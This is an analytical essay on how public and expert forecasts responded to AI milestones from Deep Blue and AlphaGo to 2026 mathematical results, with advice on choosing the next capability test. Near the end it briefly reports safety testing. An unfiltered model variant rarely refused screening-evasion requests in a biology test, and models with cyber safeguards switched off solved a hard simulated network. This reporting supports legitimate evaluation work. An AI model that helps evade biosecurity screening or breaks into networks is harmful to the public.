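In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Millions of people who had never thought much about AI now knew of one striking result and little else. Accounts of the public's reaction often treat fear of AI, attention to AI and changed forecasts of what AI can do as the same thing, but they do not always change together. A week of alarming headlines may make a newspaper reader more afraid of AI without convincing them that it is more capable. A Go enthusiast may be delighted to conclude that computers can do far more than expected.

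There is good evidence that some people were afraid. *Us vs. Them* (2017) interviewed 22 people about the match. They tended to talk about AlphaGo as an "other" comparable to a human, and feared it might one day threaten humanity's existence. The sample is too small to show how common this fear was.

*AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016) cites news reports that many South Koreans had become more afraid of AI. It also describes a British Science Association survey, released around the time of the match, in which 60% of respondents feared that AI would take over jobs and 36% that it would destroy humanity. The survey was not designed to measure the effect of the match, and a single set of answers can't show whether opinion had changed. A fear of losing jobs also doesn't show what people thought a Go program could do.

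Fear may also depend on how newspapers describe an event. The Chinese press was more likely than the American press to present AlphaGo as non-threatening, perhaps because Go has a different place in the two cultures. Readers in both countries read about the same five games, so different evidence about AI can't explain any difference in alarm that the coverage caused. But a count of how newspapers framed the match doesn't show what their readers believed.

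In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, the 97 people who read articles about catastrophic risks changed their views of AI substantially in one sitting. This supports the idea that reading alone can change attitudes, so a rise in concern after a heavily reported match could come from the reporting as much as from the match.

The surge of attention is the easiest of the three reactions to establish. South Koreans called it the "AlphaGo shock". Maeng's *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society* (2018) describes the match as the first time all of Korean society witnessed the power of AI. The World Economic Forum had recently promoted the idea of a "Fourth Industrial Revolution", and the two phrases soon became linked. Maeng argues that both were vague enough for people to misunderstand each other in useful ways, which helped keep the discussion of AI going. Politicians, companies and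 parents could all discuss the AlphaGo shock without agreeing on what AlphaGo had shown.

Developers had reasons to encourage a broad interpretation. In *The technological drama of AI*, Minocher (2024) points out that a company that has spent heavily on a board game needs to explain why it matters. After Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, IBM spoke of using the system to develop medicines, identify DNA and manage nuclear arsenals. DeepMind later mentioned protein folding and drug discovery in connection with AlphaGo. The companies had told the public which other skills to think of, so people were not generalizing from the games alone.

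Go players were in a better position to judge. Minocher studied more than 800 posts from an online Go forum between 2016 and 2020, along with newsletters from the American Go Association. As well as marvelling at AlphaGo or fearing it, the players argued about what its play meant, adapted their own ideas about the game, and helped build an alternative system called LeelaZero.

The reaction that matters most for the evaluator's question is how people changed their forecasts of what AI would be able to do, which is also the hardest to recover from the public record. To measure this, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after the match about a specific ability, such as diagnosing an illness or translating a novel. Asking whether people are worried about AI or have heard of AlphaGo doesn't measure it.

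Even a poll like that would need to separate forecasts about AlphaGo itself, which could only play Go, from forecasts about what developers could build next with similar methods. The match was evidence for the second kind of forecast. The AI researcher Stuart Russell told Conn that AlphaGo combined techniques that were mostly decades old, and that its success suggested they "may be more powerful than we thought". The match may therefore have been a good reason to expect better medical software from developers within a few years, though not from AlphaGo itself.

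## How expert forecasts responded to game-playing milestones

AI researchers and practiced forecasters left a fuller written record than the public did. Some of their forecasts were about the milestones themselves, such as the year a computer would beat the best Go player. Others were about what else AI would be able to do, and people sometimes revised these forecasts after a milestone. The two kinds are worth separating because someone could correctly expect a computer to win at Go in 2016 and still draw bad conclusions from that win about self-driving cars.

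### Chess and general intelligence

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. They had a practical reason to think so, because a chess program has to look ahead and there are far too many possible continuations to examine them all. According to the Computer History Museum, early AI researchers recognized that brute-force search wouldn't work on the hardware of the time, so they looked for ways to use human knowledge and rules of thumb to discard most of the possibilities. If that was the only way to play well, a champion program would need something like human judgment.

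Douglas Hofstadter gave the best-known version of this belief in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Hofstadter thought any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game by saying, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

Deep Blue disproved Hofstadter's prediction that a program would need general intelligence to beat every human at chess. Davis, writing after Kasparov won their first match in 1996, noted that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It could only produce very good moves. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the individual moves and working out where the program was weak. Deep Blue won the rematch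 a year later, which showed that a program could beat the champion without that ability too.

Hofstadter had already changed his mind about chess by February 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he said in an article carried by The Spokesman-Review. He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a program could bypass deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping wings.

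His expectations for other abilities changed much less. He now said that music and literature, unlike chess, required a soul. He did not acknowledge until 2007 that the chess result and a car that had driven itself across the Nevada desert had come sooner than he expected. He also said then that faster computers might be leading to machines with something in common with human minds.

The belief that chess requires general intelligence depends on the chance that a narrow program, one without general intelligence, can win. Suppose an observer gives a new chess computer a 1% chance of having general intelligence and is sure that any system with it would win. If the observer thinks a narrow program has a 0.1% chance of winning, a win raises the probability of general intelligence from 1% to 91%. If a narrow program has a 50% chance, a win raises it only to 2%. In 1979 it seemed natural to give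 a narrow program a low chance, since every strong chess player anyone had met was a person.

Deep Blue showed that programmers could find a way around thought in chess, and observers should then have considered it more likely that they could do so in other tasks, such as Go or translation. This doesn't mean that every task has such a shortcut, and a winning system may still have the ability people expected. Finding out whether it does requires examining how the system works or asking it questions like Davis's.

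Some forecasts of the chess milestone were too early and others too late. *ComputerChess History* mentions Simon and Newell's 1958 prediction that machines would defeat all humans within ten years, which took 39. The same account, written after Kasparov had beaten the computer Deep Thought, said it might take a few more years for a machine to defeat him. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits to having been too cautious in telling an introductory AI class, after Kasparov's win in 1996, that computers were many years away from challenging the best players.

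### Forecasts for Go before 2016

People had treated chess as a test of whether AI could match human intelligence, and they soon treated Go the same way. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, The New York Times wrote that a computer win over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing", according to Smithsonian Magazine. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* quotes the article's estimate that such a win might take a hundred years or longer.

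Computer Go enthusiasts were more hopeful. That same year, one of them, Darren Cook, collected predictions, as *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) describes. John Tromp, a researcher and strong amateur player, found them too optimistic and bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He beat the program Many Faces of Go by four games to none in 2010, but lost to another, Zen19, by three games to one in January 2012.

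The post's author had expected that nobody could build a strong Go program without a much better understanding of human cognition. Zen19 instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out thousands of partly random games from candidate moves and favors the moves that lead to the most wins. Readers pointed out that Zen19 also contained a lot of hand-coded Go knowledge, but its programmers, like the builders of Deep Blue in chess, had not needed a theory of how people think.

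By then, forecasters could also measure how quickly Go programs were improving. Zen19 had risen from 1-dan in 2009 to 5-dan in 2012 on a popular Go server. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that programs would keep gaining about one rank a year. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) reports two shorter forecasts, one from Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the trend as it stood in 2011, and one from Michael Bowling, who had built a poker program.

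| Forecast made in | Source | Time until a computer beats the best players | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | The New York Times | A hundred years, maybe longer | 2097 or later |
| 2011 | Yamashita | 4 years | 2015 |
| 2014 | Bostrom | About a decade | About 2024 |
| 2015 | Bowling | At most 5 years | 2020 or earlier |

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, one year after Yamashita's forecast date of 2015. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers to date top human-level play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. By that measure, Yamashita's forecast was two years early.

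Yamashita's forecast was close partly by luck. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks a new extrapolation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date. Researchers then began adding neural networks to Go programs, and DeepMind put a large team and far more hardware into the problem, which roughly offset the slowdown.

### Whether AlphaGo surprised forecasters

On January 27, 2016, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016), Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, said that researchers had not expected the win so soon. Victoria Krakovna, another AI researcher, said that many experts had thought it was more than a decade away.

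Brundage replied that nobody had ever rigorously polled experts on Go. The claim that experts expected Go to take another decade rested on the views of a few people, such as Rémi Coulom, the designer of the Go program Crazy Stone. Bowling had disagreed. At a gathering of game AI specialists about a year earlier, the general view was that Google or another company could speed up progress if it made a serious effort.

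The forecasts for AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol are better recorded. In early March, users of two forecasting sites, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, gave AlphaGo a 64% and a 65% chance of winning, respectively. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later remembered superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) putting it at around 20%. When others pointed to the figures from the two sites, Yudkowsky answered that those sites were open to everyone and that superforecasters in particular had given lower numbers.

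The disagreement matters because an event should change other forecasts less when people expected it. Let B be some other achievement, such as an AI system that can diagnose a certain illness by 2020. Before the match, a consistent forecaster's probability for B is

P(B) = P(win) × P(B | win) + P(loss) × P(B | loss)

Two forecasters might both put B at 30% after an AlphaGo win and 20% after a loss. If one gives AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, their P(B) before the match is 26.5%, and a win raises it by 3.5 points. If the other gives AlphaGo a 20% chance, their P(B) starts at 22%, and a win raises it by 8 points. The second forecaster's estimate rises more only because they thought a win was less likely.

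Many people probably revised their forecasts most in January, when they learned that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. A researcher measuring AlphaGo's effect on expert opinion would therefore need forecasts from before January 27. Comparing forecasts from the weeks before and after the match in March would miss much of the change.

### Large and small updates

Yudkowsky made one of the largest revisions on record on the day AlphaGo was announced. He wrote that AlphaGo was a sign that little time remained before advanced AI, though Deep Blue and robotic cars had not been. His first main reason was that the result was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. His second was that people learn Go largely by intuition, and AlphaGo's neural networks could match strong earlier programs without looking ahead. To Yudkowsky, this suggested that human intelligence was less complicated than people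 had assumed, and that existing algorithms already captured some of its foundations.

Others saw little reason to revise their forecasts. Bostrom, quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Google's Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse of How Powerful AI Will Be* (2016), described the technology as "very much continuous" with several years of earlier work. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* describes AlphaGo as a combination of familiar methods, excellent engineering and powerful but fairly standard hardware, with no genuinely new insight in its algorithms. One participant in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's post said the result should move the expected date of human-level AI only very slightly closer, as one more example of researchers getting something complex to work.

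Several experts held views in between. Rossi thought the techniques seemed general enough to apply outside games. The computer scientist Bart Selman told Conn that AlphaGo was a bigger advance in AI research than Deep Blue because it was the first clear combination of deep learning with a search algorithm.

Brundage, who gave the most detailed argument for a modest revision, adjusted the result for hardware, data and effort before comparing it with the trend. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more computing power than was reported for any earlier Go program. The smallest version used 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, and was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. Hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to over 3,000 on the Elo scale, where a player with an 800-point lead should win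 about 99% of games. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project and a large collection of human games. After these adjustments, Brundage wasn't sure that AlphaGo was ahead of the trend at all.

These adjustments weaken Yudkowsky's point about the trend, but not his point about intuition. Deep Blue's method was of little use outside chess, while developers were already applying neural networks to images, speech and robots. Brundage accepted this, but considered AlphaGo much stronger evidence of progress on general methods for building narrow systems than of progress on building general systems. The same distinction applies to any narrow superhuman result.

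Yudkowsky also suggested that the next sign might be a similar jump in machine programming. Machine programming did advance faster than most experts expected, but mainly through language models trained on huge amounts of text and code, not through AlphaGo's combination of self-play and search. This progress therefore fits his broad claim about neural networks but doesn't show that AlphaGo in particular was good evidence for it.

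### What the 2016 survey can show

Later that year, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach various levels of ability. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median answer gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2057. Nobody had asked the same people the same question before AlphaGo, so the survey can't show whether the match changed their minds.

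Earlier and later surveys are poor substitutes because they used different definitions and sampled different people. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked AI researchers a similar question and got a median of 2040. In 2019, after further AI successes in Go, poker and StarCraft, Baobao Zhang and colleagues got a date of about 2060. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, while AI Impacts asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2019 survey used yet another definition, so its later date doesn't show that winning at games made experts more pessimistic.

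Wording had a large effect even within the 2016 survey. The median forecast for when AI would have an even chance of matching people was 40 years away when the question was about all tasks, and 90 years away when it was about all occupations. The second date should not be later, because an AI that can do every task can also do every job. Since a change in wording moved the median by 50 years, a 17-year shift between surveys with different definitions can't reveal the effect of one Go match.

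Researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in about 30 years, compared with 74 for those who had studied in North America. The gap may have been just as wide in 2015, before the AlphaGo shock in South Korea, so the shock may not explain it.

The survey is more useful for checking forecasts of specific milestones. Levermore (2023) scored the experts' forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing simple programs in Python, and judged that AI had achieved 10 of them by February 2023. The experts' forecasts implied about nine. Levermore used the Brier score:

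Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to come 1.5 times as soon (0.29). When Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, the score was 0.31, which suggests the experts had some idea of which tasks would come first.

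The comparison with shuffled forecasts is weaker than it looks because Levermore shuffled only once. With the same data and rounding, the average score over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the experts. A forecaster who gave every task the experts' average probability of 21% would have scored 0.22. The experts were about right on how many milestones AI would reach, but there is little evidence that they knew which ones it would reach.

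Levermore also found that AI had progressed faster than predicted in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The difference is clear when similar tasks from the list are put together:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Median forecast for an even chance | Achieved by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games, such as StarCraft, Angry Birds and poker | 7 | 5 years | 1 |
| Writing essays, answering questions and programming | 5 | 10 years | 4 |

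Soon after AlphaGo's victory, experts expected AI to reach milestones in games before those in language, but the language milestones came first. The experts may have given too much weight to recent success at games, but we can't tell without a survey from before the match. The game tasks also had restrictions that question answering did not. For example, the StarCraft program had to play from a video of the screen, and a new Go program had to beat the best players after training on no more games than they had played.

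### Poker, StarCraft and later results

Experts predicted a poker milestone well but responded to it very poorly. In a 2016 survey, the median expert expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker by 2019. In 2019, a program called Pluribus beat professionals, including a former champion of that event. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that when Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording, the median expert expected such a program in 2027.

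Perhaps the respondents assumed that nobody would ask about something AI had already done, and took the question to mean something harder. Alexander doubts that this explains everything. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and, according to the judges Alexander cites, achieved five more milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. Alexander suspects that many respondents give a number of years that sounds reasonable for a problem of that difficulty, whatever year it is. Between the two surveys, the median predicted date for the milestones moved about three years later, halfway between staying the same and staying the same number of years away.

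Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast dates for all seven game milestones moved later, by a median of six years. Experts therefore typically thought these milestones were as far away as before, even though programs had beaten professionals at poker and StarCraft in the meantime. The mathematics forecasts moved earlier, from 2051 to 2027 for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for university students, and from 2066 to 2037 for routinely proving theorems worthy of top journals. The 2037 date looks late after the proofs of 2026. But only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016, so these changes may partly reflect a different group of people.

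Brundage made a set of forecasts in January 2017, less than a year after AlphaGo's win, and later scored them in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), getting a Brier score of 0.22. Brundage had given a 90% chance that no human would defeat AlphaGo that year, and none did. Brundage had also given an 80% chance that the best median score on a set of Atari games would reach between 300% and 500% of a human tester's score. It reached 434%, although the system that did it used much more computing power than earlier ones.

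Forecasts of other abilities were less accurate. Brundage had given a 70% chance of an impressive result in transfer between tasks and a 60% chance that developers would essentially solve speech recognition, but neither happened. In his own assessment, his forecasts were most accurate when he could extend a measured trend and least accurate when he relied on a few optimistic experts or a sense that a field was "hot".

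Brundage had also given an even chance that an AI system would beat a professional at StarCraft by the end of 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals in December of that year. A single 50% forecast shows nothing about a forecaster's skill. Brundage also did not say how an AlphaStar win would change his other expectations.

Metaculus has a longer record for general AI. Alexander describes a question about when a single system will be able to pass a college admissions test, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games, among other things. Users' estimate fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose, before falling sharply around April 2022, following Google's language model PaLM. DeepMind announced Gato soon afterwards, a single network that could play Atari games, chat, caption images and control a robot arm. ChatGPT and GPT-4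 barely changed the estimate.

These movements are large, but they came too late to show any reaction to AlphaGo or to the poker and StarCraft results. Cicero, a Meta program that played the negotiation game Diplomacy well against people, appeared in November 2022, during the flat period. ChatGPT came out the same month, so any change would have been hard to attribute to Cicero.

A striking result may cause a sudden drop in a forecast only indirectly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast on Metaculus and worked at OpenAI, told other users that such a result often leads people to revisit an old estimate and think harder about it. They might have changed it just as much if something else had prompted them to revisit it.

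### Asking the same people twice

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) comes closer to what is needed. In the summer of 2025 the Institute asked a panel how much impact AI would have on society by 2040, and in April and May 2026 it asked again. Panelists spread their probabilities over a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The averages for people who answered both times were:

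| Group | Summer 2025 | April and May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The wording and the people surveyed stayed the same, so neither can explain the change. This rules out the main problems with comparing the surveys from 2012 to 2022.

Individual forecasts moved in different directions, which the averages don't show. After nine months of rapid progress, 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one level. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" (level 8) the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, so part of the change was growing agreement on that level.

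The panel's design still makes it impossible to attribute the change to any one result. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but the panel's earlier round took place that summer, so some of the "before" answers may reflect the news. Many other AI results followed before the second round. Also, the question was about AI's impact on society, so a panelist could have raised their forecast because companies were adopting AI faster, without expecting any new ability.

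In the 2026 round, the Institute also asked for forecasts of a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to the level the panel had expected almost eight months later.

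To measure how such a result affects other forecasts, the Institute could ask for conditional forecasts in advance. Before METR publishes a score, each panelist would estimate the chance that AI will reach another milestone, say in medical diagnosis, first assuming the score is above 3 hours and then assuming it is below. The difference between the two estimates shows how strongly the panelist connects the abilities. After the score comes out, the Institute would ask for the medical forecast again. If the score is above 3 hours and a panelist who had said 30% for that case now says 45%, either something other than the score changed the forecast, or the panelist reacted to the score more strongly than they had expected to.

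## Choosing the next test, with the mathematical results of 2026 as the case

A single superhuman score usually leaves a wide range of plausible results on any other task. Another test can narrow that range, but tests take time and money, and the one that correlates best with the target skill may mostly repeat what the first score showed.

### How much a second test adds

Suppose the known score A has a correlation of 0.5 with the target skill. If all the scores are jointly normal, A leaves 1 − 0.5², or 0.75, of the target's variance unexplained. The evaluator can run only one more test. Test 1 has a correlation of 0.6 with the target and 0.8 with A. Test 2 has a correlation of 0.5 with the target and only 0.1 with A.

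Write r for A's correlation with the target, t for the new test's correlation with the target, and c for the new test's correlation with A. The new test reduces the unexplained variance by

(t − r × c)² / (1 − c²)

The product r × c is the correlation the new test would have with the target if A accounted for the whole connection between them. Only the excess over that is new information. For the two tests, the variance left is

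test 1: 0.75 − (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8)² / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.75 − 0.11 = 0.64

test 2: 0.75 − (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1)² / (1 − 0.1²) = 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55

Test 2 is the better choice, even though it is less closely related to the target. If the system scored +4 on A, the evaluator already expects about +3.2 on test 1 and would learn little from a score near that. On test 2 the system could easily score anywhere from −1.5 to +2.3.

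Without a score on A, test 1 would be better, because it would leave 0.64 of the variance unexplained and test 2 would leave 0.75. Test 1 leaves about 0.64 with or without A, so the score on A adds almost no information once the evaluator has run test 1.

We never know the correlations exactly, but Test 2 remains the right choice as long as its correlation with the target is above about 0.38.

A short sample of the target task itself is often better than either. Even if luck accounts for half the variance in scores on the sample, the sample leaves only 43% of the target's variance unexplained. For example, someone who wants to know whether a system can translate novels could have it translate one chapter.

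These figures assume that the new test still separates the best systems. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory to find which biology tasks still do. Many tasks were no longer informative, but a set of difficult ones still distinguished between models. A question that a system has a 50% chance of answering correctly can provide up to one bit of information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and at that rate a question provides at most 0.14 bits.

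Sometimes the most useful next step is to ask the developer how it trained the system. In the earlier example of targeted training, a score of 3 meant a general ability of either about 2.4 or about 0.3, with nearly equal probability. About two-thirds of the variance in that forecast comes from not knowing whether the developer targeted the task. Training records that answered this question would remove that part of the variance without a new test.

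### When a weak inference justifies action

An evaluator can have good reason to test for a dangerous ability that the system probably lacks. If a precaution would prevent the harm completely, it is worth taking when

cost of the precaution < probability of the ability × harm it would cause

In the earlier case, a score of +4 on A, with a correlation of 0.3, raised the chance of exceeding +3 on B from 0.13% to 3%. If a system above +3 would cause $100 million of damage and restricting access would cost $5 million, the expected damage is now $3 million, so restricting access isn't yet worth the cost.

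A test may be worth paying for. A perfect test would reveal the ability in 3% of cases, and the developer would restrict access only then. This would lower the expected cost from $3 million to $150,000, so the test is worth up to $2.85 million. Before the score on A was known, the same test would have been worth only about $120,000.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. If this one detects the ability 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time, it is worth about $1.8 million. A positive result raises the chance of the ability from 3% to 20%. Restricting access is then clearly worthwhile, because the expected damage is $20 million. But there is still an 80% chance that the system doesn't have the ability, so the developer should restrict access without announcing that the system is dangerous.

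The estimate of harm matters at least as much as the correlation. If the damage were $10 billion, a probability of 0.05% would justify the $5 million precaution, and the developer should have restricted access before seeing any score on A.

A test can also be useful for a reason nobody expected. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment of biological risks that began three weeks before the model's release. The testers found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. They also found that an early variant, running without the model's separate filters, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them.

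### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

A Lean proof can still mislead if the code proves a slightly different statement or exploits a bug in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled out these problems within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly this statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming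 languages, accepted the result.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, written with Claude. It passed the same kinds of check.

The result is therefore correct, but the evaluator also needs to know how far it reflects Claude's own ability. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge had Claude combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and guided the work to the right analogous problem. Claude then moved ahead of him. The timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16.

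Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasts the months Alpöge and Claude worked together with the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The October results are less famous, but they are better evidence of what a model can do without an expert's help.

Selection bias is less of a worry than usual. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that people could suspect earlier famous results just happened to be easy for AI, but they had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. Claude also had no existing proof to copy.

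At least one earlier attempt had failed. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude could not prove the hypothesis but had improved a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. The proof came three months later, so that failure was a poor guide to what the next combination of model, mathematician and method could do.

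Explaining a proof is a different skill from finding one. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements that it does not prove. In August, Alpöge used Claude to write a paper of nearly 100 pages on a famous geometry problem about the six-dimensional sphere. In Quanta Magazine, the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called the paper "poorly written".

### Freelance work and research judgment

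The Remote Labor Index (RLI), which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but matched professionals on only about a fifth of freelance projects. It did far better on both than the agents of 2025.

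Models did worse at judging research proposals. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was confident and saw a clear difference. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researcher preferred. Guessing would score 50%, and other researchers would score an estimated 77%.

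In August, Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored near chance. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so a score slightly below 50% doesn't show that a model prefers bad proposals. A reader of *TASTE* objected on LessWrong that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used little text and had no web search.

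These results come from different systems:

| Result | System |
|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Claude, guided by Alpöge |
| 41.3% on the RLI | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 60% on TASTE in August | Claude Fable 5 |
| Below chance on TASTE in November | GPT-6.2 Astra |

Rubinstein credits the proof to "Anthropic's Claude" without naming a version, so an evaluator can't treat the four results as a profile of one model's abilities.

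### Which estimates the proof should change most

A single proof has no z-score, but the system's rank can be used to estimate one. If the system that produced the proof is the best mathematician among 20 contemporaries, a reasonable starting estimate is about +1.9, the expected top score in a group of that size, regardless of how famous the problem is.

The correlations below are assumptions about systems of the same generation. They are lower than Epoch AI's medians of 0.79 and 0.68, which cover several generations.

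| Target skill | Assumed correlation | Expected z-score | Chance of being above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other formal proof, algorithm design and cryptanalysis | 0.6 | 1.14 | 92% |
| Software | 0.4 | 0.76 | 80% |
| Research judgment | 0.25 | 0.48 | 69% |
| Freelance work | 0.2 | 0.38 | 65% |
| Physical tasks | 0.1 | 0.19 | 58% |

Other proofs are the first choice for the next test because they use the same knowledge and the same automatic checker. Algorithm design and cryptanalysis (finding weaknesses in codes) also depend on mathematics, and a researcher can often verify a success, so a system that produces many wrong ideas can still do well at all three.

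Even here, forecasters can update too much. Mowshowitz reports that a prediction market's probability that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. That problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The jump was justified only if the Riemann proof was at least 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is resolved by then as in one where it isn't. Mowshowitz called the move an overreaction, but also thought 5% had been too low. Starting from 15%, a rise to 50% requires a ratio of less than 6.

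Software comes second because a Lean proof is itself code, and tests can catch many programming errors, although a program that passes its tests can still fail to do what the customer wanted. In the transfer experiments, training on mathematics also improved programming, though one of the three gains was close to zero.

Research judgment includes choosing a promising approach, which was part of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. But Alpöge made some of those choices, and no program can check whether a research proposal is worthwhile. Freelance work needs several skills, and one weak skill can spoil a project. Physical tasks depend on perception and movement, which writing a proof doesn't require.

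Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. His forecast supports testing the system on checkable tasks first, but it concerns what developers could build with those methods, not what this system can already do.

The ranking also assumes that nobody has tested the target skill directly. If the evaluator already has a software score with a noise variance of 0.25, the weight on the proof falls from 0.4 to about 0.09. Direct software tests are common, so in practice the proof should barely change the estimate of software skill.

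### Comparing the ranking with known results

The results nearest to the proof fit the ranking. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher used 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find a way to effectively halve its key strength. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

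Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 in July to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In September, according to Scientific American, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down, and the company had the proof certified in Lean. By November, evaluators already had good reason to expect more such proofs, so the Riemann result should have changed their expectations less than it would have in June.

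Skill with software also extended to attacks on computer networks. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that both models solved the Institute's hardest simulated network, whose designers had not deliberately planted a way in. The Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what ordinary users could do.

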